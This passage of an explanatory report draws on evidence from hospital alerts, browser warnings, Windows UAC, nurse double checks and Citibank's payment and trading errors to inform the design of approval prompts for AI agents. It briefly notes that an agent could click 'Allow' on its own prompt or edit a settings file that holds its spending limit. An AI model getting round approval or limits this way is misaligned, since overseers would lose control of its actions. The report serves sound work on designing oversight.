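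Retyping may also work less well with agents than it did in the trial. A doctor placing an order already has a particular patient in mind, so typing the initials gives them a chance to notice that the record is someone else's. When an agent proposes to delete `reports/2023`, the user may never have thought about which folder to delete. They would then copy the name from the prompt, as a clinician in the Bronx could copy the initials from the header, and confirm whatever the agent had chosen.

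A better version would ask the user before showing the agent's choice. The user would type which year's reports to delete, and the software would compare the answer with the agent's command. None of these trials tested that arrangement, and it would be intolerable for routine work. It could suit the occasional irreversible deletion, provided the user knows the answer.

### Photographs, clearer names and a limit that failed

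Some hospitals have reduced wrong-patient orders, without asking clinicians to do anything, by showing the patient's photograph at the top of the record so that doctors can see when they have opened the wrong one. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients, links photographs to significantly fewer wrong-patient orders, with no added time. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of an apparent wrong-patient order in a children's hospital system when the record had a photograph.

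That is about as large as the effect of retyping, but the evidence is weaker because photographs were not randomly assigned. A child who arrives in an emergency may be less likely to have one and more likely to have a hurried doctor. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and settings, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. Research on prescribing alerts has the same weakness. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, includes several studies of alerts that do not interrupt the clinician. All of them had positive results, but none was a randomized trial.

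Distinctive names can help in the same way. Newborn babies often enter the records before they have a first name, so an intensive care unit might hold a Babygirl Jackson, a Babygirl Johnson and a Babygirl Jones. Columbia University describes how Adelman and colleagues replaced these with names based on the mother's, such as Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson. The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36% in a before-and-after study of one 50-bed unit. Software teams create the same problem when they call two databases `customers-1` and `customers-2`. Calling them `customers-live` and `customers-test` would make the approval prompt easier to judge, as well as every log and command that includes the names.

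A more restrictive idea was to let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Safety experts reasoned that somebody with several records open could easily type in the wrong one, and US national guidance recommended the limit in 2016. Adelman and another team then tested it on 3,356 clinicians, half of whom could open one record at a time and half up to four. The error rates were almost the same, at 88 per 100,000 ordering sessions in the one-record group and 91 in the other.

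The trial was less decisive than those numbers suggest, because the clinicians who were free to open several records placed most of their orders with only one open. Among them, errors increased with the number of open records, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers took the setting into account. Clinicians in hospital wards and emergency departments opened more records and made more errors, probably because they were busy and faced constant interruptions, which a limit on open records doesn't reduce.

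*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limit on open records also led clinicians who needed a second record to borrow a colleague's login or give orders by word of mouth. Both are riskier than having two records open. Like the bypassing of machine guards, these workarounds were responses to a safeguard that got in the way of necessary work. The revised guidance drops the limit and recommends photographs more strongly.

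### Asking for a reason

Most drug alerts are meant to change the mind of a doctor who intends to prescribe the drug, not to catch slips. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested whether requiring more effort to respond would make such an alert more effective. Their alert warned about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

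The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a standard commercial alert that needed no response or an alert that required an answer. The trial's registration in Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert* describes that answer as a specific reason for overriding the alert. Clinicians heeded 28% of the standard alerts and 25% of those that required a reason. There is no sign that the extra work helped, though the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a moderate benefit or a considerable harm.

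Typing a reason and typing a patient's initials take similar effort, so effort alone cannot explain why only the initials helped. Typing the initials can make a doctor notice that a wrong-patient order conflicts with what they already know. A doctor who has decided to prescribe a painkiller can always give a reason, usually the one that led to the decision. Typing that reason makes the doctor defend the order without showing them any new fact against it.

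Lambert tested a request for information that falls somewhere between the two. At hospitals in New York and Chicago, an alert appeared when a doctor ordered a drug and the patient's record listed no condition that the drug treats. The doctor could then add the condition. A doctor ordering a diabetes drug in the wrong record might notice then that the patient does not have diabetes. After the alerts began, doctors abandoned an order before signing it and then placed it for another patient 276 times per 100,000 orders, up from 156 before.

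If those were all errors that the alert had caught, doctors should have signed fewer wrong-patient orders. But Lambert found no significant change in the number of orders that doctors signed and then retracted, possibly because this count included many orders that never triggered an alert, which would have diluted any effect. The pandemic also disrupted the New York hospitals during the study. The alerts had a much clearer effect on record-keeping, since doctors added a condition to the patient's record about three times as often.

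On this evidence, users would mostly type phrases like "needed for the task" if an approval prompt made them explain why they were allowing an action, as designers sometimes propose. A question with an answer the software can check is more likely to work. Before an agent sends an email, for example, the software could ask the user which company the recipient works for and compare the answer with the email address.

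### Hard stops and the cost of a false block

In August 2006, the month the painkiller trial began, Strom's group started another trial with a much stronger alert. It concerned the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter. The software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because a determined clinician could still get past it.

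They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the block or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians who met the block gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the other group. The painkiller alert that required a reason had no comparable effect on prescribing.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. Four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm. Strom recalled that the same board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that the board thought it unethical to leave the other group without it.

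Those four patients complicate the main result, because Strom and colleagues counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. A doctor who gave up on an urgently needed order would therefore count as a success. The 57.2% combines orders that were rightly stopped with orders that should have gone through, and readers can't tell from it how many there were of each. For an agent, these would be harmful actions caught and safe actions wrongly refused.

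As a rough comparison, if clinicians facing the block had behaved like the other group, they would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. By that estimate, the block stopped about 85 additional orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients, or one known delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. Nobody reported how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so it is unclear whether the benefit justified the delays.

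The decision can be put more generally. Let *p* be the share of blocked actions that really are harmful, *H* the harm of letting one of those through, and *D* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking everything in the category is better than allowing everything when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

If a delay is a tenth as bad as the harm, a block is worthwhile once more than one in eleven blocked actions is harmful. If a delay is as bad as the harm, more than half must be harmful. In hospitals, *D* is often high because a patient with a serious infection cannot wait. Some patients also need the combination that the block forbids. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reason, such as those with HIV.

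For an agent, *D* is usually small. If the software wrongly refuses to delete a folder, the folder stays there until somebody corrects the mistake. *D* is larger when an agent has to renew a website's security certificate before midnight or cancel a mistaken order before the warehouse ships it. A designer who blocks by default needs to know which actions can't safely be delayed.

A software fault can also block orders wrongly. While testing the retyping check, the Bronx hospital found that clinicians who misidentified a patient could no longer place any orders for that patient, even correct ones, for the rest of the visit. The staff fixed the fault quickly.

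After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals replaced the block with a telephone call from a pharmacist. When someone orders both drugs, the pharmacist now calls to work out whether the prescription should change. The pharmacist can ask about the patient, which a fixed rule cannot do, and can let an urgent order go ahead. The equivalent for an agent would be a block that a second person can lift within minutes. This requires somebody on duty, so it is realistic for a company's payments but much less so for someone working alone.

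It also works only if blocks are rare. In a review of hard stops quoted by TechTarget, Powers and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians accepted the blocks well, probably because they seldom met one. The reviewers recommend involving users in the design and actively looking for harm after launch. Strom's group found the four delays because somebody was monitoring the patients. Makers of agent software would have to look for equivalent harm, such as tasks that users abandon after a refusal, because every block looks like a success in a log of blocked actions.

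## Security dialogs in Windows and web browsers

Windows Vista, released in 2007, required the user's permission before any change that affected the whole computer, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. Microsoft called this feature User Account Control (UAC). It is a closer precedent for agent prompts than hospital alerts are, because software had to wait for a person's approval before acting, often in the middle of a task the person had started.

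### User Account Control

In *User Account Control*, published in October 2008 while Microsoft was developing Windows 7, Microsoft vice president Fathi explained that about three quarters of computers had a single account with full administrative rights. Any program on those computers, including a virus, could change anything. User Account Control (UAC) gave programs ordinary rights until one needed more. Windows then switched the screen to a protected mode to ask the user for approval, so that malicious software could not imitate the prompt. Agents that operate a mouse and keyboard raise a related problem, since an agent could click "Allow" on its own request if the prompt appears on a screen it controls.

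In Windows Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (measured from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours). After the first major update, that share fell to a third. One user complained of having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do".

People with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit, which the approval rates alone can't establish. Better evidence comes from a laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one.

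Much of the trouble came from the software that triggered the prompts. At first, 775,312 different programs and tasks triggered them, many with no need for administrative rights. By August 2008, after developers had updated their programs, the number had fallen to 168,149. Windows itself still caused about 40% of prompts, and running a program downloaded in Internet Explorer often produced two in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

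Windows 7 let users choose among four levels of notification, as Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes. The default level asked when a program tried to change the system, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Computerworld reported that a Microsoft executive promised 29% fewer prompts. Microsoft also tested new dialogs that showed where a file came from and highlighted verified publishers, and 83% of participants could then explain why the dialog had appeared. That is a large gain in understanding, but it doesn't measure how often people blocked harmful programs, since someone can know why a prompt appeared and still let in a virus.

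The Windows 7 default would be hard to copy for an agent. Windows could treat a change made in its own control panel as the user's decision, but when an agent changes a setting, the action looks the same whether the user asked for it or never considered it. The changes made to programs to reduce prompts are easier to copy. If an agent keeps asking to write to a system folder, a developer can often change the project so that it writes somewhere harmless.

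### How often people heed browser warnings

Laboratory studies in the 2000s persuaded many security experts that people click through any warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief by recording responses to 25.4 million Chrome and Firefox warnings during ordinary browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. The users had agreed to share usage data.

Some of the warnings appeared for sites listed as known sources of malicious software (malware) or phishing, tricking people into giving away passwords and other details. Others appeared when the browser could not verify a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people bypassed to reach the site.

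| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Rates this far apart refute the belief that people ignore every warning. Firefox users turned back from more than nine in ten malware warnings.

The rows measure different things, though. Nearly every malware and phishing warning is correct, so someone who clicks through one is almost certainly heading to a dangerous site. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured server, which the browser usually can't distinguish from an attack, so many of the Chrome users who bypassed them may have been right to do so.

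The gap of 37 percentage points between the two browsers' certificate warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered an exception by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back at one site's warning but bypasses another site's warning to visit it nine times. In Firefox they would see two warnings and bypass one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome they would see ten and bypass nine, a rate of 90% for the same behavior. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its figures left out some of the warnings people would be most likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking accounts for at most 15 points of the gap.

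Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues isolated the effect of design in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* by showing randomly chosen Chrome users a near copy of Firefox's warning in August 2013. Users clicked through the copy 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, which might have lowered the rate by another 8 points. Design therefore explains roughly 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

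Several plausible design features made almost no difference. Requiring an extra click deterred hardly anyone, since 98% of the people who clicked the first button on the copied warning also clicked the second. A drawing of a policeman staring at the user didn't help either. This left Felt and colleagues with the wording, the layout and the choice of default button as likely explanations. Google later gave Chrome a certificate warning that visually favored the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded certificate warnings rose from 37% to 62%.

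Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognized issuer, the most common certificate error, and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. They bypassed about half of the unrecognized-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret the pattern as fatigue. But a certificate that has just expired may also surprise people who have used the site without trouble before, so frequency might not fully explain the difference.

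Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If an agent prompt puts details such as the full command or the recipient's address behind a "Details" link, most people probably won't see them.

Firefox's low clickthrough rate on malware warnings may be partly because it showed no warning when a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a source listed as malicious. It silently blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which people might not believe about a site they trusted. An agent's software could often do what Firefox did, for example by removing a suspicious attachment and opening the rest of the email.

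### Making people engage with the important field

A dialog can also require people to do something with the critical information before they continue. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this on 2,277 people who believed they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need a Microsoft browser plugin. The installation dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft", and the researchers varied how it drew attention to the name.

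| Dialog | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the genuine publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% |
| A second pop-up asking people to look at the name | 45% | 32% |
| Name in yellow on black | 61% | 35% |
| Pointer swiped across the name | 64% | 44% |
| Name retyped | 68% | 40% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 69% | 40% |

With the ordinary dialog, people refused the fake publisher about as often as the genuine one, so the publisher's name had almost no influence on their decisions. Most of the other designs increased refusals of the fake publisher much more than refusals of the genuine one. Swiping alone did not have a statistically significant advantage over the ordinary dialog in this experiment, but swiping combined with the moving highlight did.

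Some people noticed the fake name and installed the software anyway. Of the 96 people who had to retype the name, 23 installed the software and could pick out the misspelling afterwards. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that they had antivirus software. More highlighting would not have helped them, because they had seen the clue but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

In a second experiment, a game asked for access to either a harmless website cookie or every file on the computer. Doubling the wait from five to ten seconds raised refusals of the dangerous request from 73% to 81%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless one from 64% to 76%. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but some people seem to have given up.

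### After the twentieth dialog

Those participants each saw the dialog once. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people answer a stream of nearly identical pop-ups in which only the "Yes" button worked. The emphasized field showed the number of pop-ups so far. In most versions, it changed after two and a half minutes to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow-on-black text had worked well on people who saw it once, but after repetition it did no better than the ordinary dialog, at 15%. The figure rose to 58% when people had to swipe across the field and to 73% when they had to retype its contents.

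Everyone in that experiment had seen many pop-ups, so it could not show how much attention had declined. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups that saw only a few pop-ups before the change. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of that study with the same software. The table gives the share of people who responded to the change immediately.

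| Pop-ups before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Both studies found that the ordinary dialog lost about half its effect within twenty repetitions, which take most people a minute or two, but their results for swiping differed. In the 2014 study, swiping barely weakened, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues described it and retyping as resilient to habituation. In the 2019 study, the figure for swiping fell from 55% to 37%, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. Swiping still worked much better than the ordinary dialog, but designers should not assume that it will keep working indefinitely.

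People got quicker at swiping with practice. The first swipe took a median of more than half a minute, mostly because they had to learn what to do. By the twentieth pop-up, swiping took 2.7 seconds longer than an ordinary click in both studies, but retyping stayed slow.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much time the extra attention takes. In the 2019 data, swiping raised the share of people who noticed the change by 22 percentage points after twenty pop-ups. If it raised the share of harmful requests that users caught by the same amount, and one request in a hundred were harmful, users would spend about 20 minutes swiping for each additional harmful request they caught. If one in a thousand were harmful, they would spend more than three hours.

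Answering pop-ups was the participants' only task, so they may have paid more attention than someone trying to finish other work. But they faced no penalty for missing the change, which could have made them careless. Busse and colleagues tested whether having money at stake mattered in an experiment with 1,236 people, some of whom earned a small bonus for each correct approval and lost all of it if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. The bonus lowered the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. Swiping again worked better, offsetting most of the harm from twenty earlier dialogs.

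### Changing appearance and lookalike dialogs

Anderson, Vance and colleagues used brain scans to observe habituation to warnings. According to the summary by Busse and colleagues, activity in the brain's visual processing center dropped when people saw a warning they had become used to. The drop was smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing, and a week-long study confirmed the result. In a talk reported by CIO (2017), Vance recommended small but noticeable changes to make alerts harder to ignore.

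The scans measure how much the brain processes an image, not whether the person makes a good decision. They are consistent with what happened to the yellow-on-black text, which was striking at first but never changed. A design that relies on appearance apparently has to keep changing, but an agent prompt that changed at random would be harder to read. It would make more sense to vary the appearance with the content, so that a prompt to delete a database looks very different from a prompt to run a test.

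Habituation may also spread from one dialog to another. In what psychologists call generalization, a weakened response to one thing carries over to others that resemble it. On that theory, someone who dismisses routine notifications all day will respond less to a security warning in the same kind of box, even if they have never seen that warning. Pindrop quotes Vance's judgment that frequent notifications "likely contribute to people ignoring rare warnings". Most coding agents ask about trivial and serious actions in the same box with the same buttons, the arrangement in which generalization would do the most harm.

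Timing matters as well. Vance worked with Chrome's engineers to find better moments for a message, such as the end of a video, and people were significantly less likely to ignore messages shown then.

### Applying the browser evidence to agents

Browser warnings are rare compared with agent prompts. Based on Akhawe and Felt's counts, a copy of Chrome that showed any certificate warnings showed an average of about four in just under five weeks. A coding agent can ask for approval more often than that in a single task. The high rates at which people heeded malware warnings therefore come from a setting where warnings were infrequent, which is seldom true for agent users. The pop-up experiments are probably a better guide to a long session with a coding agent.

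Browser warnings are also based on evidence, such as a site's presence on a blocklist or a failed certificate. Leaving the site is nearly always the right choice, so designers can steer everyone toward it and count each user who leaves as a success. Ordinary agent prompts appear without such evidence, and most of the actions they cover are harmless, so steering users toward "Deny" would mainly lead them to refuse harmless actions. Strong visual steering suits the few requests that an automated reviewer or a fixed rule has already flagged as suspicious.

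Swiping and retyping depend on the designer knowing which field matters. In the plugin dialog, it was always the publisher's name. For an agent's email it might be the recipient, and for a payment the account and the amount, so designers could build a suitable dialog for each. A long terminal command has no such field. The order of two options may make it dangerous, and a user who swiped across the whole line would touch the critical part without learning anything about it.

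The fake publisher was also a relatively easy test, since anyone who looked closely could see the misspelling. By contrast, users can't tell from a folder's name whether they still need the files inside.

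## Citibank's mistaken payment of 2020 and mistaken trade of 2022

Twice in two years, staff at the American bank Citigroup approved a transaction that was more than a hundred times too large. In the first case, three people in turn approved a loan payment, and in the second, one trader clicked through two warning screens. Both approvals are unusually well documented because a court and two regulators later published what the screens displayed.

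### The Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a large loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million of interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money as principal, which Revlon did not yet have to repay.

According to the trial court's findings of February 2021, the error began with a workaround in Flexcube, the bank's loan software. One group of lenders was leaving the loan, and the easiest way to record this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Every lender would receive interest, while staff would divert the principal to a "wash account" that kept the money inside the bank.

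To divert the principal to the wash account, staff had to enter that account in three fields, labeled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. They entered it only in PRINCIPAL. *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Lowenstein, describes the resulting screen, on which the PRINCIPAL line showed an instruction to overwrite the default settlement instruction. The default was to pay the lenders, so anyone who forgot a field sent money out of the bank. With a fail-safe default, the principal would have stayed in the bank until someone deliberately released it.

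The bank required three people to approve such a payment. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough. The instruction manual listed all three fields, but the label made the mistake easy, since the principal was what they wanted to divert. In the email asking for final approval, the second contractor correctly noted that the principal was set to the wash account, but didn't describe what the software would do. The manager replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to wash.

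One more warning appeared before the money left: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." The contractor chose to continue when prompted.

The warning was true, but it was no help. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so a correct payment would have produced the same message. The general rule is that

odds of an error after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if there is an error ÷ chance of the warning if there isn't).

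A warning that appears whether or not a payment is mistaken doesn't help even an attentive reader spot a mistake. A message saying that about $900 million was going to lenders, of which $7.8 million was interest, would have contradicted what all three people handling the payment believed. They could also have understood it without knowing what the FRONT and FUND fields did.

Staff discovered the payment the next day and at first thought the software had malfunctioned. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to give back more than $500 million. The trial court let them keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, two years and a month after the payment (Bloomberg News, *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case*, 2022).

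### Whether a second checker catches errors

Adding approvers is a common response to a serious error, and the arithmetic looks encouraging. If each approver misses one error in five, and they miss them independently, three approvers together miss fewer than one in a hundred. But the Revlon approvers did not fail independently. Let *s* be the share of errors that nobody on the team can catch because everyone holds the same wrong belief, and let *m* be the chance that an approver misses any other error. Then with *n* approvers,

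share of errors missed = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ.

If *s* is 5% and *m* is 20%, one approver misses 24% of errors, three miss 5.8% and four miss 5.2%. Approvers after the third add almost nothing, so the only way to do much better is to reduce the shared misunderstanding.

Hospitals have tried to achieve that independence when nurses give medicines. In an independent double check, two nurses each verify the drug and dose without telling the other what they expect to find. In a primed check, the first nurse shares those details, and the second may simply confirm them. The manager's approval at Citibank was a primed check because the manager had already read what to expect in the Revlon email.

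In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses performed one for only 36 of them (1%), too few to evaluate, and a primed check for 92.5%. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the required checks had no clear effect, though the estimate is consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error.

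The results were different for doses where checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of those doses, and errors occurred in 29 per 100 checked doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the rest. Less experienced nurses asked for a check more often, so a nurse who asked may have had a real doubt for the colleague to resolve. But because nurses chose which doses to check, those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

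In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted a dosing error in a simulation and randomly assigned pairs of nurses to use a single or double check. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check caught the error, compared with two of the 22 assigned to a single check. This is encouraging for double checks, but chance could explain much of the difference between such small groups, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review of 13 studies, found only three of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one did not, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

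Even when double-checking works, it can take a lot of staff time. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications, or about one error prevented for every 1,160 checks. In Sydney, a check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. At that rate, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. The figure is rough because the two studies counted errors differently, but it is a strong argument against requiring a second approver for everything.

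*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how closely nurses follow double-checking rules. Nurses skipped checks when they were interrupted, could not find a colleague or thought the risk was low. The review also notes that each checker may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. It recommends requiring double checks mainly in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them independently.

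An approver who sees only the agent's own summary is primed to agree with it, whether the approver is a second person or a second model that receives the first one's explanation along with its conclusion. A second approver would be more independent if the prompt asked for their answer before showing the agent's choice, as suggested earlier for deletions. For a payment like Revlon's, an approver who had seen only the original instruction would enter $7.8 million, which would not match the amount about to leave the bank. The instruction has to come from a source other than the agent, because an agent that misread the amount would pass on its mistake.

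### A $58 million sale becomes a $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The *Final Notices* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates large banks and investment firms, give an almost minute-by-minute account of what followed.

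The trader was selling a basket, a group of shares traded together, that tracked a European stock index. The spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, which accepted either a value in dollars or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

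The trader checked the size of the order in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total, and the trader would have had a reason to look at one of them if the software had left the broken field blank.

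At 08:56, a window opened with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and reading all the warnings would have taken 40 screens. Sixty-five warnings reported hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the other 646 were soft. Most of the soft warnings resulted from a single typing error and flagged orders for individual stocks, for example because an order exceeded $50 million or was large relative to the stock's usual daily trading.

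One soft warning did concern the whole basket. It should have shown that the total exceeded a $100 million limit, but because of the missing price it showed that the total value "cannot be found". It was also at the bottom of the list, and the trader chose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The window's only other button was "Cancel all".

The hard blocks stopped 58 of the stock orders, worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window, called "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the number of remaining orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion).

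Nobody saw the total in the Revlon payment, but this second window did show the correct total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and it didn't help. Neither regulator establishes why. The trader had already checked the size once and seen the expected number, and had just dismissed a much longer window. The total was also in a table without a comparison figure, such as the desk's usual order size. Any of these, or simple haste, could have contributed. Showing the total effect makes it possible to notice an error, but a single number on a routine confirmation screen is weak protection.

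| What happened to the order | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

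The shares sold came to $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended sale. The total would have been far higher if the trader had chosen to sell immediately, but a program was set to sell the shares in small batches over the rest of the day, which left time to stop the order. At 09:07, while looking at a separate risk report, the trader saw a large and rapidly growing short position where there should have been a long one. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30.

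The trader found the error by using a different source of information, much as an independent checker would. The monitoring staff did not find it. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. A leading index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, and the firm lost $48 million.

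### The limit that London lacked

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the block was set at $4 billion. The London desk used the same order system, but nobody had extended the block to it. Its only check on total value was the soft warning at $100 million. Its hard limits, $2 billion or 200 million shares, applied to each stock separately, so an order spread across 349 stocks could be very large without most of its parts reaching a hard limit.

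A hard block at $4 billion would have cancelled the whole basket before the trader had to decide anything. It would also have wrongly refused almost no trades, because the limit was nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade. A hard block is easiest to justify at a value that is never right. In the hospital trial, a nearly hard stop delayed treatment for patients who needed it, because the forbidden combination of drugs was sometimes right.

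Such a high limit misses smaller errors. If the trader had typed an extra zero, the order would have been $580 million, far below the block. Only the soft warning covers orders between $100 million and $4 billion, so the firm would still need a warning that traders read. That warning should also have become a block when the total value was missing, because the software could not check whether the order was within its limit. Instead, the software let the trader proceed.

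Limits can also change over time without proper review. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold for suspending sales of a stock from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the mistaken trade, when staff restored it to 5%. In another of the firm's systems, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of price quotes between January 2020 and February 2021 without knowing that they needed approval. A spending limit for an agent would be just as weak if the agent, or a hurried user, could edit the settings file that contains it.

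### What the regulators faulted

The regulators treated the lack of a block on total value as the most serious fault. The FCA called such a block the "primary preventive control" for an order of the wrong size. The regulators also criticized the design of the warning window, which is unusual in an official penalty. The window mixed hard blocks with soft warnings, although only the warnings required a decision. It displayed 18 lines at a time and let traders override every soft warning without scrolling through the list.

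Combining the 646 soft warnings into one statement of the basket's total value, with the $100 million limit beside it, would do more than forcing traders to scroll to the end of the warnings, the obvious remedy for the last criticism. Scrolling would have taken them past the warning about the total, but few people would still be reading after hundreds of lines about individual stocks. The browser experiments also found that an extra click deterred hardly anyone.

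Citigroup had earlier evidence that people were dismissing these warnings. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody in its European business was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits and sent an order that a software change had altered by mistake, causing a minor loss. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader indicated that the warning appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. This fits habituation, although the regulators did not measure how often traders overrode warnings or how many errors the same window had stopped.

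The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. The fines covered the limits and the monitoring as well as the window, so they don't measure what a badly designed prompt costs. However, the FCA based its calculation on the London business's revenue since May 2013, when New York got its block, so London's lack of a safeguard that New York already had increased the fine.

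Within two weeks of the trade, Citigroup added a $4 billion block in London and lowered the hard limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The British regulators applied general rules about effective controls after something had gone wrong, whereas the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight in advance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

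These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is usually outside both groups, but an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered.

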